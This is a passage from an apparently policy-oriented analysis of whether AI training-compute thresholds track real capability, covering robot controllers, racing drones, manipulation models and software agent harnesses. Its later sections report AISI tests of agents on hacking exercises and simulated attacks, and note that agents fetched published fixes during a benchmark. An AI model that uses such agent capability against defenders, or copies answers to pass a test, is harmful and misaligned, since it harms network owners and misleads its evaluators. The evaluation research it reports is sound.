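| Has accurate statistics, nodes separate | 33.69% |
| Has accurate statistics, nodes connected | 33.83% |

Agents with the simpler controller did barely better than chance when they had to learn to predict, but almost as well as those with the full controller when they had accurate statistics. The controller's complexity was measured by how much information passed between its nodes. Among the more successful learners with connected nodes, complexity rose during the first 400 steps, then fell well below that of the unsuccessful agents, which stayed high throughout the 20,000 steps. The successful agents also made more use of their interaction with the track, as measured by a sensor-based version of MC_W.

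These are tiny agents, and even the better learners were stuck about 85% of the time, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much complexity a practical robot needs. But it is a clear exception to the simple rule. It also suggests that a complex controller may have been needed to find the behaviour that a simple one now produces, unless someone supplied the knowledge the learner would have had to acquire.

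A robot body that eventually performs well can still take a long time to train. In *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) evolved simulated robots made of soft and rigid blocks and trained a separate controller for each body. Among the 250 best designs for carrying a box, the rank correlation between how quickly the controller learned and how well the robot eventually performed was 0.05. In one pair, the faster learner was ahead after 1,000 rounds of training, but the slower one ended up performing much better. A developer who wants the most capable robot may therefore have to choose a body that needs more training.

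### "The body is not there to compute"

In *The body is not there to compute*, the roboticist Matej Hoffmann (2025) objects to describing what the body does as computation. He accepts that a well-designed body simplifies control, but says that an unpowered walker is just "pure physics walking", because nobody designed it to compute anything. If walking down a ramp is computation, he argues, then so is every other physical process. He recalls that the researcher Inman Harvey, after hearing a talk on morphological computation, said he agreed with all of it but would call it "morphological non-computation".

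Hoffmann acknowledges that some bodies can be made to compute. One robot's body computed a logical function, and researchers have used the movements of soft, octopus-like arms to reproduce the behaviour of other complex systems. He regards these as demonstrations with little practical use so far.

He also doubts that measures from information theory will help engineers design robots. These measures divide continuous movement into a limited number of states and steps, as the hopping study did with its 300 divisions. They are also at best an indirect guide to performance. He thinks it is simpler to measure how well the robot does the task and train it to do better.

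A regulator can set aside both the argument about the word and the one about Otto's notebook. But Hoffmann's point about physics is a reason to doubt that a compute threshold can be corrected. A falling leg performs no additions or multiplications, so there is no number of operations to add to the model's total. An engineer could count the operations needed to simulate the leg, but that number would depend on how detailed the simulation was.

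### Bits while acting and FLOP in training

The information that passes through a controller cannot be converted into training compute either. In the funnel example, an engineer could detect the ball with a light beam across the left outlet, which would take no training, or with a camera and a neural network trained with 10^15 FLOP to recognise the ball in photographs. Both controllers would gather the same 1 bit about where the ball is. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is the same for both, because it includes the information gathered but not the computation used to extract it.

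Adding up the information a controller processes over time doesn't give its training compute either. A thermostat that makes one on-or-off decision a minute can process up to 525,600 bits in a year with no training compute. The three hoppers in the 2015 study ran on short control formulas that the researchers tuned, so none of them had any training compute, yet their MC_W scores ranged from 4.96 to 7.22 bits. In Langer and Ay's successful agents, the controller became less complex as learning continued, while total training compute could only rise.

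So a controller can score low on these measures no matter how much compute was used to train it. The measures can still help an investigator find where in a task the controller contributes little, which is where a controller trained with less compute is most likely to work. Confirming that it works requires testing it on the task.

### The cost of a good body

A count of training compute leaves out the work that goes into a good body or a convenient environment, as it does the work of designing Brooks's controllers. Evolution produced the muscle properties that helped the simulated hopper, and engineers shaped McGeer's walker.

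Computers increasingly do some of the design, so part of the hidden effort is computation. In each of Song and colleagues' main runs, the program evaluated 1,000 bodies. At the longest setting, it trained a controller for each body for 3,000 rounds, or 3 million rounds in total. If a company then sold the best robot, that robot's controller would account for 3,000 of those rounds, or 0.1%. A rule that counts the training of a single finished model would normally exclude the other 999 controllers, much as it excludes a language-model developer's discarded experiments.

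Counting the compute used in the design search would still leave these robots far below a legal threshold. Song and colleagues used small neural networks and ran the whole search on ordinary server processors, without graphics chips. Their method for stopping training early, when further rounds were unlikely to change which bodies survived, reduced the average to between 584 and 1,064 rounds per body, depending on the task. The more important problem is that a design search can improve a robot without adding to the compute counted for its final controller, which weakens the link between counted compute and ability.

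Patterson traces the recent boom in affordable legged robots to the low-geared legs that Sangbae Kim and his colleagues developed for the MIT Cheetah, a four-legged research robot. Anyone who buys one of these affordable robots and trains a new controller for it benefits from that design work without having done any of it.

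## Training compute and ability in today's drones and robots

A cheap robot body is only useful if someone can train a good controller for it. For some demanding physical tasks, training one takes very little compute. Autonomous racing drones now compete with the best human pilots, and their builders have published enough detail to compare the drones' training compute with the legal thresholds. Training robots that handle objects takes much more compute, though still far less than training leading language models, and most of these robots are not yet reliable outside simple, controlled tasks.

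### Swift and the champions

In drone racing, pilots fly small four-propeller drones through a series of gates while wearing headsets that show the view from the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presented Swift, a drone that flew itself at the level of human world champions.

Swift carried a tracking camera, sensors for acceleration and rotation, and a small computer. Conventional software used the sensor readings to estimate the drone's position and speed, but the estimate drifted during fast flight. To correct the drift, a neural network detected the corners of the gates in the camera image, and the software used the gates as landmarks on its map of the track.

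The controller was a second neural network. It received 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners, and 4 for its own previous command. It used these to calculate a new command, made up of a total thrust and three rates of rotation. A standard flight-control program then turned the command into motor speeds. The controller had two layers of 128 nodes and about 21,000 parameters. The 70-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example has more than three million times as many.

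Kaufmann and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error in a simulation, with 100 drones flying at once. The drones received rewards for progress towards the next gate and penalties for crashing. Training for 100 million simulated steps took 50 minutes on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card sold mainly for video games. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the recordings to make the simulation more realistic, and trained the controller for another 20 million steps.

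The card's speed puts an upper limit on the compute. Its peak is about 3.6 × 10^13 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. If the extra steps ran at the same rate as the first 100 million, the whole training took about an hour:

3.6 × 10^13 operations per second × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP

The European threshold of 10^25 operations is about 77 million times higher than this upper limit for the controller. The controller's actual training compute was probably much lower than the limit, because such a small network cannot use the card's full capacity. Six operations per parameter for each of the 120 million steps comes to 1.5 × 10^13. The training method goes over its data several times and also trains a second network to evaluate the first, but the total is probably still below 10^15.

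The limit does not include the network that detected the gates. Even if that network had trained on the same card for a full day, the total would be about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about one three-millionth of the European threshold.

Swift raced three champions after each had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. Of its 10 losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Swift took 40 milliseconds to respond to its sensors, compared with an average reaction time of 220 milliseconds for expert pilots.

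But Swift could not recover from a crash, though the human pilots often did, and a change in lighting could have made its vision fail. The researchers had also needed an external motion-capture system that tracked the drone precisely in order to tune Swift.

### The races of 2025 and 2026

Later teams managed without external tracking. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone with a stereo camera that matched professional pilots in arenas without tracking equipment. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers supplied the drones and allowed only a single camera and motion sensors. The drone entered by a team from Delft University of Technology beat 13 other autonomous drones and three human champions, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), whose researchers had developed the control method for spacecraft.

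*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, whose controller had three layers of 64 nodes, or roughly 10,000 parameters, about half as many as Swift's. It ran on the drone's 480 MHz flight-control processor and sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, while a separate onboard computer processed the images. The drone flew two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds and reached about 100 km/h.

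In the knockout rounds, the organisers recorded no finishing time for any of the three human opponents in their heats against the Delft drone, or for the drone itself in the final. The drone therefore won partly because its opponents failed, but it was also faster. It finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the best human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds.

The drone was less reliable when it flew faster. The team's most reliable controller completed 88% of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds to finish the course. The faster controller, which won the time trial, completed 5 of 7 flights. The drone also had no way to detect other aircraft, and in a race between four autonomous drones it flew into one of them.

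The MonoRace paper describes a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported in October 2026 that the drone had no preloaded map of the course. The software used the gates' known size and shape to work out where the drone was, so MonoRace had a niche much like those of the older robots. Its vision system would have failed on a course with round gates, whereas a human pilot would have adapted at once.

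A human won the next Abu Dhabi final, in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim and a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute were tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the ninth heat. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim could recover from a fall and the drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with the drone's camera and that air disturbed by another drone could disrupt its sensors.

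Many people can now attempt this kind of work. About 3,000 teams took part in the virtual qualifying rounds of the AI Grand Prix, an autonomous drone race organised by the defence company Anduril in 2026 (Troha, 2026, *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*). Contestants submitted software to fly a standard drone, according to Semafor's report on the contest's announcement, and the top prize was $500,000 and a job at Anduril. Each drone had one camera and no satellite positioning (Brejlová, *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*).

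### Military drones

Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that fast autonomous flight has offensive and defensive military uses, though they hope its main applications will be civilian. Armed forces are buying small drones in large numbers. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that the US Defense Department planned to buy about 60,000 from the winners of a competition.

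The size of that order does not show how many of the drones can fly themselves, because a person can pilot a small drone by radio. The races also do not show how well an autonomous drone would work as a weapon. A racing drone passes fixed, clearly marked gates in a known order, while an attack may involve finding a hidden or moving target and distinguishing a soldier from a civilian. Those tasks are closer to the ones Clark and Toribio called representation-hungry. A drone that cannot do them could still be useful as a weapon, because a human operator can do them and leave only the flying to the machine.

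The races show that skilled, very fast flight needs almost no training compute. A developer trains the controller once and copies it, so the training compute is the same however many drones use it. Sixty thousand drones with Swift's controller could do far more damage than one, but the two cases would fall on the same side of any training compute threshold.

### Robots that handle objects

Folding laundry or fitting a cable takes more varied skills than flying through gates. Most robots that attempt such tasks use large neural networks, and many of these networks start as vision-language models trained on images and text. Developers then train them further on recordings of robots at work. The result is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

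Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had performed manipulation tasks on real robots. Based on trends as of August 2025, the largest of them used about 1% as much training compute as leading AI models in other fields.

| Robot model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10^20 | 12,000 |
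| PaLM-SayCan (Google) | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 |
| Helix (Figure AI) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10^22 | 110 |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 160 |
| GR00T-N1.5 (Nvidia) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 17 |

π0.5 was about 1,600 times below the California threshold. PaLM-SayCan is an outlier because it used a complete large language model, unchanged, as one of its parts.

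In Epoch AI's fitted trend, training compute rises about 4.5-fold a year. If that trend had continued, the largest robot models would have reached 10^25 FLOP in mid-2026, but their reported sizes suggest that most did not. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, September 2026) puts most leading robot models at between 5 and 14 billion parameters, with Physical Intelligence's π0.7 at the lower end. By the 6ND rule, a model with 5 billion parameters would need about 330 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, about nine times the 36 trillion in the European Commission's example of a small model trained on a lot of text.

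Chiam and colleagues attribute the models' small sizes to the need to react in time. A language model can take a minute to answer, but a slow robot will act on a scene that has already changed. Developers therefore choose a model that fits the available hardware. Figure runs Helix entirely on the robot, while π0.7 runs on a single H100 chip off the robot. Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero needs two even more powerful chips to produce about seven updates a second.

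Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed what autonomous robots could do in February 2026:

| Task | Best evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Moving varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists | Commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed | Validated in the laboratory |
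| Unlocking a door with a key | About a fifth of human speed, with no test on other locks | Significant limits in the laboratory |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | A robot positioned planks of one type while a person put in the screws | Early research |

Robots could fold laundry and tidy rooms in homes they had not been trained in, but none had cooked a complete recipe. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, which means using a skill on new objects or in new places. Kirsh described the same weakness in robots built to handle one kind of object at a time. A warehouse operator can avoid the problem by arranging the building around the robot, which a household cannot easily do.

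Some of the remaining skills may need less hardware than engineers expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of test tasks says he had thought inserting a key would require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robot learned to do this from camera images, after people demonstrated the task by remote control. For most of the test tasks, the company collected less than nine hours of data per task, and the robot succeeded only about 52% of the time on average.

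### Evidence that more compute helps

Several studies suggest that adding compute and data makes a large difference in manipulation. The difference should be small if coupling and good design could make up for a lack of training in most physical tasks.

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers on robots that use large pretrained models for experiments that varied the amount of data, model size or compute. They found that success on robot tasks improved with all three, roughly following power laws like those for language models, and that performance rose faster with scale in robotics than in language. They expected more data and compute to improve robots significantly.

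There is less evidence on compute than on data or model size. Twenty-six papers varied the data and 22 varied model size, but all 24 compute experiments came from a single paper. Sartor and Thompson also accepted experiments with as few as three data points. A power law with an added constant has three adjustable values, so it can often fit three points exactly even if the law is wrong. Their sample also excludes studies of navigation alone, so it provides no evidence about racing drones.

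Rivière and Denain report that the Toyota Research Institute tested a pretrained model, fine-tuned for each task, against controllers trained for one task only. Over 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Its advantage might come from the variety of its training data as much as from the compute, since it had more of both. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that small specialised controllers will remain the best choice.

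Specialised systems are still in use, however. Rivière and Denain note that the tasks robots already do commercially, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are simpler, and purpose-built systems work well for them. Pretraining has mattered most for tasks that robots cannot yet do reliably.

### Language models as robot operators

A general-purpose AI model might also operate a robot directly, and the controller would then have been trained with as much compute as a leading language model. At Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Claude plays robotics* by connecting several companies' models to simulated and real robots in different ways.

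When the models directly controlled a simulated robot arm, they completed kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. The researchers then gave them a cursor that they could move over the camera image to find out what was at a point and how far away it was. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Adding the cursor involved no further training, so the model's training compute stayed the same. This is direct evidence that a fixed model can have very different abilities in different settings.

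Letting the models supervise MolmoAct, a pretrained vision-language-action model, also raised their success rates substantially. Most of that ability came from MolmoAct, which did better on the standard tasks without supervision. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do by itself, some of the stronger models succeeded a few times by correcting its proposed movements. Berman and colleagues conclude that tests of a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot.

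The models still had serious limits. They could issue only 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, and a legged robot needs about 83, so the simulator paused while they chose each movement. None could use a real four-legged robot's camera to guide it around a loop of office corridors. When the researchers replaced the camera with a map and asked for every command in advance, practice runs helped the models complete a simple course. Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never completed a harder one, even after 20 practice runs.

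These results date from July 2026, and Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks the limits are beginning to ease. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), he writes that newer models such as Fable and Astra could operate a robot over the internet. They are less capable than controllers built for a particular robot, and delays remain a problem, but one model could operate many kinds of robot without new onboard chips or a long engineering project for each.

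ameliakmichael, in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog*, sets out a further possibility in an essay that a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, published in August 2026. A sufficiently capable model might build much more realistic simulations, extract robot training data from ordinary videos or invent better training methods. Robotics could then improve suddenly, without the slow collection of new recordings. The essay also gives a reason for doubt. Coding agents have transformed neighbouring fields but have not yet greatly accelerated robotics, perhaps because there is no substitute for data from the physical world.

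If robots come to depend on leading models, compute thresholds will be a better guide to their abilities than they are for Swift. But a robot's controller could still fall below the thresholds in American state laws, as McCandlish said most of Anthropic's 2026 models did.

### Whose compute counts

Much of the compute in Epoch AI's estimates came from training unrelated to robots. Epoch AI counts all the training behind any parameters that affect a robot's actions. For Google's RT-2, that includes training a vision-language model and the separate image and text models that went into it. Counting only robot-specific compute gives much lower figures. The largest in a sample of ten models was about 10^23 FLOP, for GR00T-N1.5, which is roughly a sixth of that model's total.

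A still broader count would include the models that produce training data. Nvidia used its Cosmos family of video-generating models to make data for GR00T-N1. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GR00T-N1 at 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and that of the largest Cosmos model at 3 × 10^24. Adding the two would multiply the robot model's total by more than 20, but Cosmos has other uses, so it would be odd to count all of its training toward one robot model.

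Neither GR00T model exceeds 10^25 FLOP under any of these methods, but the choice of method could determine whether a robot built on a larger model does. Suppose a company starts with an existing model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP and spends another 10^23 on robot training. Counting all the training gives 2.01 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold, while counting only the company's own training gives one hundredth of the threshold.

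The full training history is the better measure of what went into the robot's abilities, since the inherited training helps it recognise objects and follow instructions. But it can also exaggerate those abilities. According to the essay on leapfrogging, π0 used a vision-language model with only 3 billion parameters, and Helix used one with 7 billion. Once such a model can identify the objects on a table, a better one does not necessarily help the robot grasp them. A robot that inherits a lot of training compute may therefore be no more capable than one that inherits little. A researcher could test this by training the same robot on top of models of different sizes and comparing the results.

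Counting the full history has another drawback for assigning responsibility, because the robot company did not train the original model and may know little about how its developer did. If that developer has already tested the model for dangerous abilities, the robot company is left to determine what the model can do with a body, which neither the inherited nor the additional compute measures.

### An easy task or too little data

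Racing drones and household robots both fall below the European threshold, but for different reasons. Swift's builders had as much simulated data as they wanted and could have trained for a week instead of an hour at little expense. When they repeated the fine-tuning with new flight data, lap times changed by only about 0.02 seconds. More training of the same kind would probably have made little difference, because the controller was already trained well enough for that track.

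Coupling is part of the reason, because each new sensor reading let the controller correct the effects of its last command. A hardware fault showed how much the Delft drone depended on these readings. During one flight, electrical interference corrupted 75% of its camera images. The drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and got through a gate, then crashed into the next.

Feedback alone was not enough, though. In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a system that followed a precalculated path and continually corrected its course. That system was the fastest under ideal conditions but could not finish a lap once the simulation included realistic errors. Learned controllers that had not trained on those errors also failed. Swift needed a small amount of the right training, a map, and a task that its designers had reduced to reaching the next gate. The experiments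 do not show how much of its success came from coupling and how much from the narrow task.

Household robots also get plenty of feedback but still fail often, so their low training compute doesn't show that little compute is enough. Epoch AI notes that several companies that build them also train much larger models and could afford to spend more. It attributes the low compute mainly to a shortage of robot data, and perhaps to hardware limits. Language-model developers could start with the text of the internet, whereas a person operating a robot by remote control produces at most 24 hours of recordings a day. If simulation or video removes that shortage, developers will have a reason to use far more compute, and some of their models may cross the thresholds as they become more capable.

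There is no reason to expect the same of racing drones. A legislator would have to lower the threshold to about 10^17 FLOP or less to cover Swift, which would also cover anyone who trained a neural network on a gaming computer for an hour.

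## Software agents: what tools and feedback add to a fixed model

When other software runs a language model's commands on a computer and returns the results, the model can use this feedback to correct itself, much as a racing drone does. Researchers can keep the model fixed, change that software and measure the effect on performance.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory, feedback and repeated attempts, and an agent is the model and harness together. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports that in several widely used coding agents, the model selects the actions, and the harness carries them out and returns the results.

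Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that crashes when it calculates the average of an empty list. The agent works in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the request, a description of the tools and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model writes a command, such as one that searches the program's files for the word "average".
3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness adds the output to the record as text and returns to the first step.

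Over the next few rounds the model opens the right file, changes a line and runs the program's tests. One test fails, with a message that the function now returns 0 where the rest of the program expects a blank. With that message added to its input, the model changes the line again and reruns the tests. When they pass, it writes a command that ends the loop. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and only the text it receives changes.

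Feedback matters most in long tasks, where errors accumulate. Suppose a hypothetical task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The model then succeeds in 36% of attempts (0.95^20). If the harness reports every error and the model repairs 80% of them, each step ends correctly 99% of the time, and the success rate rises to 82% (0.99^20).

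### What each part of a harness adds

A search tool gives an agent information that the model lacks, including other people's solutions. The model can then use an answer that it might not have been able to work out, like Otto reading an address in his notebook. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested agents on repairing real faults in published software. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

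A model that can run code can leave exact work to a program. Asked to count the errors in a file of 10,000 lines, it can write a short script instead of reading the file. The tools overlap in what they can do, much as the speed displays in the cockpit did. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from one harness, the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one out of 45. Removing both would presumably have left it unable to change any files.

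An agent can use tests to check whether its work is right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much this feedback helps. The researchers gave six leading models the same simple harness and up to 999 chances to submit an answer to each task. In one condition the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. Resubmitting improved results on all five benchmarks. Feedback on correctness helped most on a set of difficult academic questions and a set of software repairs. An attacker's agent often gets this kind of feedback from the environment, for example by trying a password and seeing whether it works.

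Independent attempts help in a different way, by raising the chance that at least one succeeds, as they did for the Cornell walking robot. McFadyen and colleagues found them most useful for questions that a model can answer without tools, and least useful for tasks where an agent builds up work in a lasting environment. A new attempt at a long software task has to redo the work of the previous one.

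Stored notes help a model work within its context window, the limit on how much text it can read at once. A long record of commands and outputs eventually fills the window, so many harnesses replace older material with a summary. A harness can also run several copies of a model as separate agents, for example one to plan, one to act and one to check.

### The same model in different harnesses

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two settings of one harness. The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. In the basic setting, the harness sent the model its full record and stopped when the record filled the context window. In the improved setting, the harness shortened older outputs as the window filled, warned the model when it kept repeating a failed command, and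 corrected a few predictable mistakes in its commands. Lewis gave the model a small window, so that space often ran out:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved, basic setting | Solved, improved setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 2 | 3 |

Most tasks in the first two benchmarks involve fixing faults in real software, while those in FeatureBench involve adding new features. The same improvements raised the scores of three other models on the Verified tasks. Many tasks came from the same few programs, and after allowing for this, Lewis found that the increase in solved tasks remained statistically significant only on SWE-bench Pro.

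The difference on SWE-bench Verified nearly disappeared when the context window was almost 13 times as large, so the improved setting mainly made up for a shortage of context space. It is still useful for running an open model on cheap hardware, where memory may be limited.

This model is almost certainly far below every legal threshold. By the 6ND rule, a model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than 15 times the 36 trillion in the European Commission's example. Lewis's experiment therefore clearly shows a low-compute model doing more in a better setting, although the tasks were ordinary repairs, not attacks.

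*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on 139 questions that involve browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest let the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another made the model write a complete plan before using tools, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Each of five models had three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by only 6.

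The 28-point figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work.

Liu and Han's main experiment gives a reason to distrust many such comparisons. They ran seven models in three finished harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and then repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best, but some combinations did differ by more than chance. For example, with one Qwen model, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than the other harnesses',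 probably because it did not resume answers that had reached a length limit.

These results are consistent because they measure gains from different starting points. Liu and Han compared products that all gave the model a working loop, so they found how little one good harness adds over another. They did not measure what a loop adds to a model without one. An earlier experiment they cite comes closer to measuring that. One harness scored 19.1% when the researchers connected it to the test environment with minimal software, and 73.4% with a full connection. An attacker can download a good harness, so the larger difference is the relevant one for a regulator assessing what a model could do.

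### More inference compute

An agent can also work on a task for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests run alongside the company Irregular on private sets of hacking exercises. Each doubling of an agent's token limit raised its success rate by roughly the same amount. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

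Irregular proposes judging such attempts by their cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

At $10 per attempt, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time costs an average of $200 per success. It can still be cheap to use if nobody notices its failures.

Very little computation is involved compared with training. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use:

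2 × (70 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 7 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about a millionth of the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train it. The actual figure may well be lower, because a harness resends much of the same text at every step and the computer can reuse its earlier calculations for it.

The effect on what agents can do is large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking exercise that a leading model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the exercise would take a skilled person. This length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

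Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, which suggests that inference compute adds to training more than it replaces it. In another AISI study, seven models attempted a simulated 32-step attack. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Better models made a much larger difference. At the lower limit, the average number of steps completed rose almost sixfold in eighteen months, from 1.7 for GPT-4o (2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

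### Why software is a helpful environment

AISI found that extra computation helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, hacking exercises and mathematics. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. The models can't examine a patient or run a test when answering these questions, so using more tokens gives them no new evidence.

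Software provides that evidence in a form a language model can use. A program's output is usually text already, whereas a robot has to extract information from images. Error messages often identify the line that failed. Most programs also wait for the next command, so a model can take a minute to reply without causing problems. Berman and colleagues, by contrast, had to pause their robot simulator while language models chose each movement.

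Software agents can also recover easily from mistakes. An agent can copy a program, try a change on the copy and delete the copy if the change fails. A thousand agents can do this at once, each on an identical copy. Physical environments are harder to reset after a mistake, such as a robot dropping a plate in a kitchen.

On someone else's network, a failed command may alert the owner, who can disconnect the agent or change the system while it works. AISI expects extra computation to help less where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable, and feedback from a well-defended network may be all three. AISI's test results may therefore overstate what the same agents could do against alert defenders.

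### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023, before most of these agents existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare such improvements with training. They called it the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train a model. C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well on the same task without the improvement. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a harness with a gain of 10 then improves it at programming:

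C′ = 10 × (2 × 10^25) = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

With the harness, the model performs at programming like one trained with twice the compute threshold in the American state laws. Its training compute under those laws is still 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, so they do not cover it. The European law covers the model with or without the harness, but it would not cover a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that the same harness made comparable to one trained with 2 × 10^25.

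Davidson and colleagues used only published results, looking for cases in which a smaller model with some addition beat a larger one without it. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

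| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 for facts, arithmetic and dates; none for translation | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent that tests and revises several solutions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

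Some additions needed further training, but this typically took less than 1% of the original compute. The figures apply to particular tasks, whereas more training tends to improve a model at many things at once. Toolformer, for example, had a translation tool and still did not translate much better. The measure also fails for tasks no model can do without a harness, because there is then no C′ to estimate.

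Gains measured on older models do not carry over to newer ones. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step, so prompting them to do so probably adds less. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had already found smaller gains from this method with more recent models. But a model can still perform better without more training compute. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, though its training compute was the same.

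In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini. On all four benchmarks tested, the best of these harnesses made it more accurate than the larger GPT-5.4 without a harness. On one benchmark, part of the gain came from a reasoning shortcut that the harness could apply every time. The result doesn't show that the two models are equal, since a user could also put GPT-5.4 in a harness, but it does show that a regulator who tests only the model without a harness may misclassify it.

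### What weak models gain

Training still limits how much a harness can add. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, had agents attempt a series of tasks while another model turned the lessons from earlier attempts into written instructions called skills. Later attempts could load these skills. On SWE-bench Verified, the models in the middle gained most:

| Model | Tasks solved at first | Largest gain, percentage points |
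|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

The strongest models had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room but used the help badly. On a separate benchmark, it loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts and followed the instructions in 14% of those, compared with 96% and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Writing the skills required much less ability than using them, as a model with 9 billion parameters wrote skills about as useful as those from Opus.

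The earlier 20-step example produces the same pattern if weaker models are also worse at repairing errors:

| Steps right first time | Errors repaired | Success without feedback | Success with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
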